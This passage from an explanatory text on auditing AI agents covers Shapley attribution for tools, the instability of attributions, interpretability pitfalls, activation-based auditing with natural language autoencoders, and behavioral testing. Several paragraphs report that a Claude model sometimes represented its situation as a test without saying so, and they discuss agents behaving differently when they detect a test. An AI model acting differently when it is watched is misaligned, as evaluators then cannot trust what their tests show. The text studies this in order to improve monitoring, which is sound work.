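*AgentSHAP* (2025) assigns each of an agent's tools a share of the agent's performance. Suppose an agent answers 40% of questions correctly with only a search engine, 90% with both a search engine and a calculator, and none with only the calculator or with neither tool. Search adds 40 points if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 65. The calculator adds nothing if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 25. An older method, TokenSHAP, does the same for the tokens of a prompt, which are words or pieces of words. *SkillShapley* (2026) values each step in a written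 procedure that an agent follows.

Interchangeable tools cause the same problem as correlated features. If an agent scores 80% with either or both of two search engines and 0% with neither, each engine gets a Shapley value of 40 percentage points. Yet removing either one doesn't change the score, because the agent can use the other. The Shapley values are correct, but an engineer who wants to know whether a tool is safe to remove should test the agent without it.

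The calculation also takes much more compute than it does for trees. *SkillShapley* points out that most estimators assume that testing each combination of players takes little compute. Ten tools have 1,024 combinations, and each needs repeated runs because a language model can give a different answer each time. Running each combination 20 times would take 20,480 runs, and the measured success rate for a combination that works half the time would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points. *AgentSHAP* samples random orders of the tools instead, which takes fewer runs but adds sampling noise.

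Some systems use Shapley shares to train agents as well as to explain them. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) develops training signals that divide credit and blame among language-model agents working together. An error in the shares would change what the agents learn.

There is less evidence on how much attributions for language models vary with retraining. Caraker and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model that takes no actions. They measured a token's importance by its attention, the weight the model gives that token when it processes the others, and checked whether neighboring tokens, such as "not" and "bad", changed order in importance between versions of the model.

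| How the versions differed | Unstable pairs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the attention weights, 10 versions | 88% | 0.637 |
| Training on movie reviews with 5 seeds, one pass | 14.5% | 0.956 |
| Training on movie reviews with 5 seeds, three passes | 14.5% | 0.965 |

The researchers treat the 88% as a result for the full Rashomon set. That would require the noisy versions to predict about as well as the original, which adding noise to a network's weights doesn't guarantee. The 14.5% is a better guide to ordinary retraining, although with five versions, a single reversal was enough to count a pair as unstable. Caraker and colleagues call the experiment suggestive and don't claim that their theorem covers attention. The experiment is also weak evidence about agents, because changing an agent's model would change its later inputs too.

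### Reading internal activity

The methods above compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Interpretability researchers also study activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Activations can reveal information that never appears in the output, but it is easy to find meaningless patterns in them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run a great many statistical tests without correcting for positive results that occur by chance.

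The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, could partly recover whether a movie review was positive, even though the network had learned nothing. Even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network had computed the sentiment.

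According to the paper, other studies have found the same weakness in feature attributions, in sparse autoencoders (which split activations into simpler features) and in some methods that intervene on a network's internal parts. The paper recommends running the same analysis on the same network with random weights and reporting only what exceeds that baseline. For probes, this test removed some false discoveries and made many effects look much smaller.

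Our auditor can use the same check for SHAP. If she shuffles the outcomes in her Bitcoin data and trains boosted trees on the result, SHAP will still rank every feature. An untrained agent also has SHAP values, and they add up exactly to the difference between its output and the baseline output, just as a trained agent's do.

Even with a random baseline, several explanations can fit the same network. The paper distinguishes two reasons for this. One is underspecification, where there are too few observations to decide between the explanations, as with our two cars at two junctions. More observations or a narrower choice of explanations can help. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient. If an agent has two internal routes for detecting a coin, disabling either one may change nothing, so the researcher has to disable both to find out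 that the agent needs at least one of them.

Some internal methods have nevertheless been useful in practice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

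Anthropic used the method to audit the language model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The method's descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes represented its situation as a test when its written output didn't mention one. On a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to these descriptions outperformed the baselines.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could help the second model reconstruct the activation while misleading a human reader, so they checked their audit findings with independent methods. This makes the findings more convincing than the descriptions would be alone.

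Interpretability teams have become more practical. Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to its behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

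Methods that examine a model's internals can answer questions that SHAP can't, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. Their explanations still need to be checked by changing something and observing the result.

### Where the evidence from tables applies

The evidence on boosted trees applies most directly to agents built from them. If boosted trees use a table of features to choose each action, every decision is an ordinary prediction. So for a fixed set of states, correlated features and retraining make SHAP rankings unstable in the same way as in a credit model.

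A trading agent usually combines a forecasting model with a rule for acting on the forecast. Suppose an agent buys only when the forecast is positive and its holdings are below a limit. If each condition is true half the time, independently of the other, the agent buys a quarter of the time. Counting buying as 1 and not buying as 0, a decision to buy is 0.75 above the average, and SHAP attributes 0.375 each to the forecast and the holdings. An auditor who explains only the forecasting model will miss the contribution of the holdings, which is half the total, because they aren't among that model's inputs. Auditors should explain the whole policy, especially since the crash test of two trading strategies gave opposite results from the same forecasts.

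To compare the agents in two markets, an auditor can first explain both policies on the same mixture of states, as she would with two forecasting models. Then she can let each policy run and explain it on the states it reaches. If the rankings agree only in the first comparison, the policies respond similarly to the same inputs but reach different states, either because the markets differ or because of the agents' own actions.

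A reinforcement-learning agent may explore different states in two training runs, and in each run it learns from the states it explored. The auditor's baseline for retraining has to include this feedback. If she retrains only on one fixed set of recordings, she will probably underestimate how much the feature rankings vary.

The evidence from tabular models applies mostly by analogy to agents that learn from pixels or text. The logic of the Attribution Impossibility still holds, since no fixed ranking can match two models whose feature rankings differ. But the survey that found unstable rankings in 68% of datasets used XGBoost models, so we can't use it to estimate instability for a language-model agent. High agreement between the rankings of hospital models is also no reason to expect the same of agents trained in two different games.

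Behavioral tests apply to every kind of agent because they don't depend on how the agent works inside. An auditor can move the coin, change the score or take away a tool, then let the agent continue long enough for the consequences to appear. She should choose these situations deliberately. If only one level in 1,000 distinguishes two goals, a random sample of 100 levels will contain none of these levels about 90% of the time. Even 300 random tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 100 failures a day for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day.

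Behavioral tests are also less reliable if the agent acts differently when it detects a test. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that this is a practical concern and that reading a model's written output isn't enough to rule it out. An auditor with access to the activations could look for signs that the agent represents its situation as a test, remove the clues that trigger them, and check whether its behavior changes.
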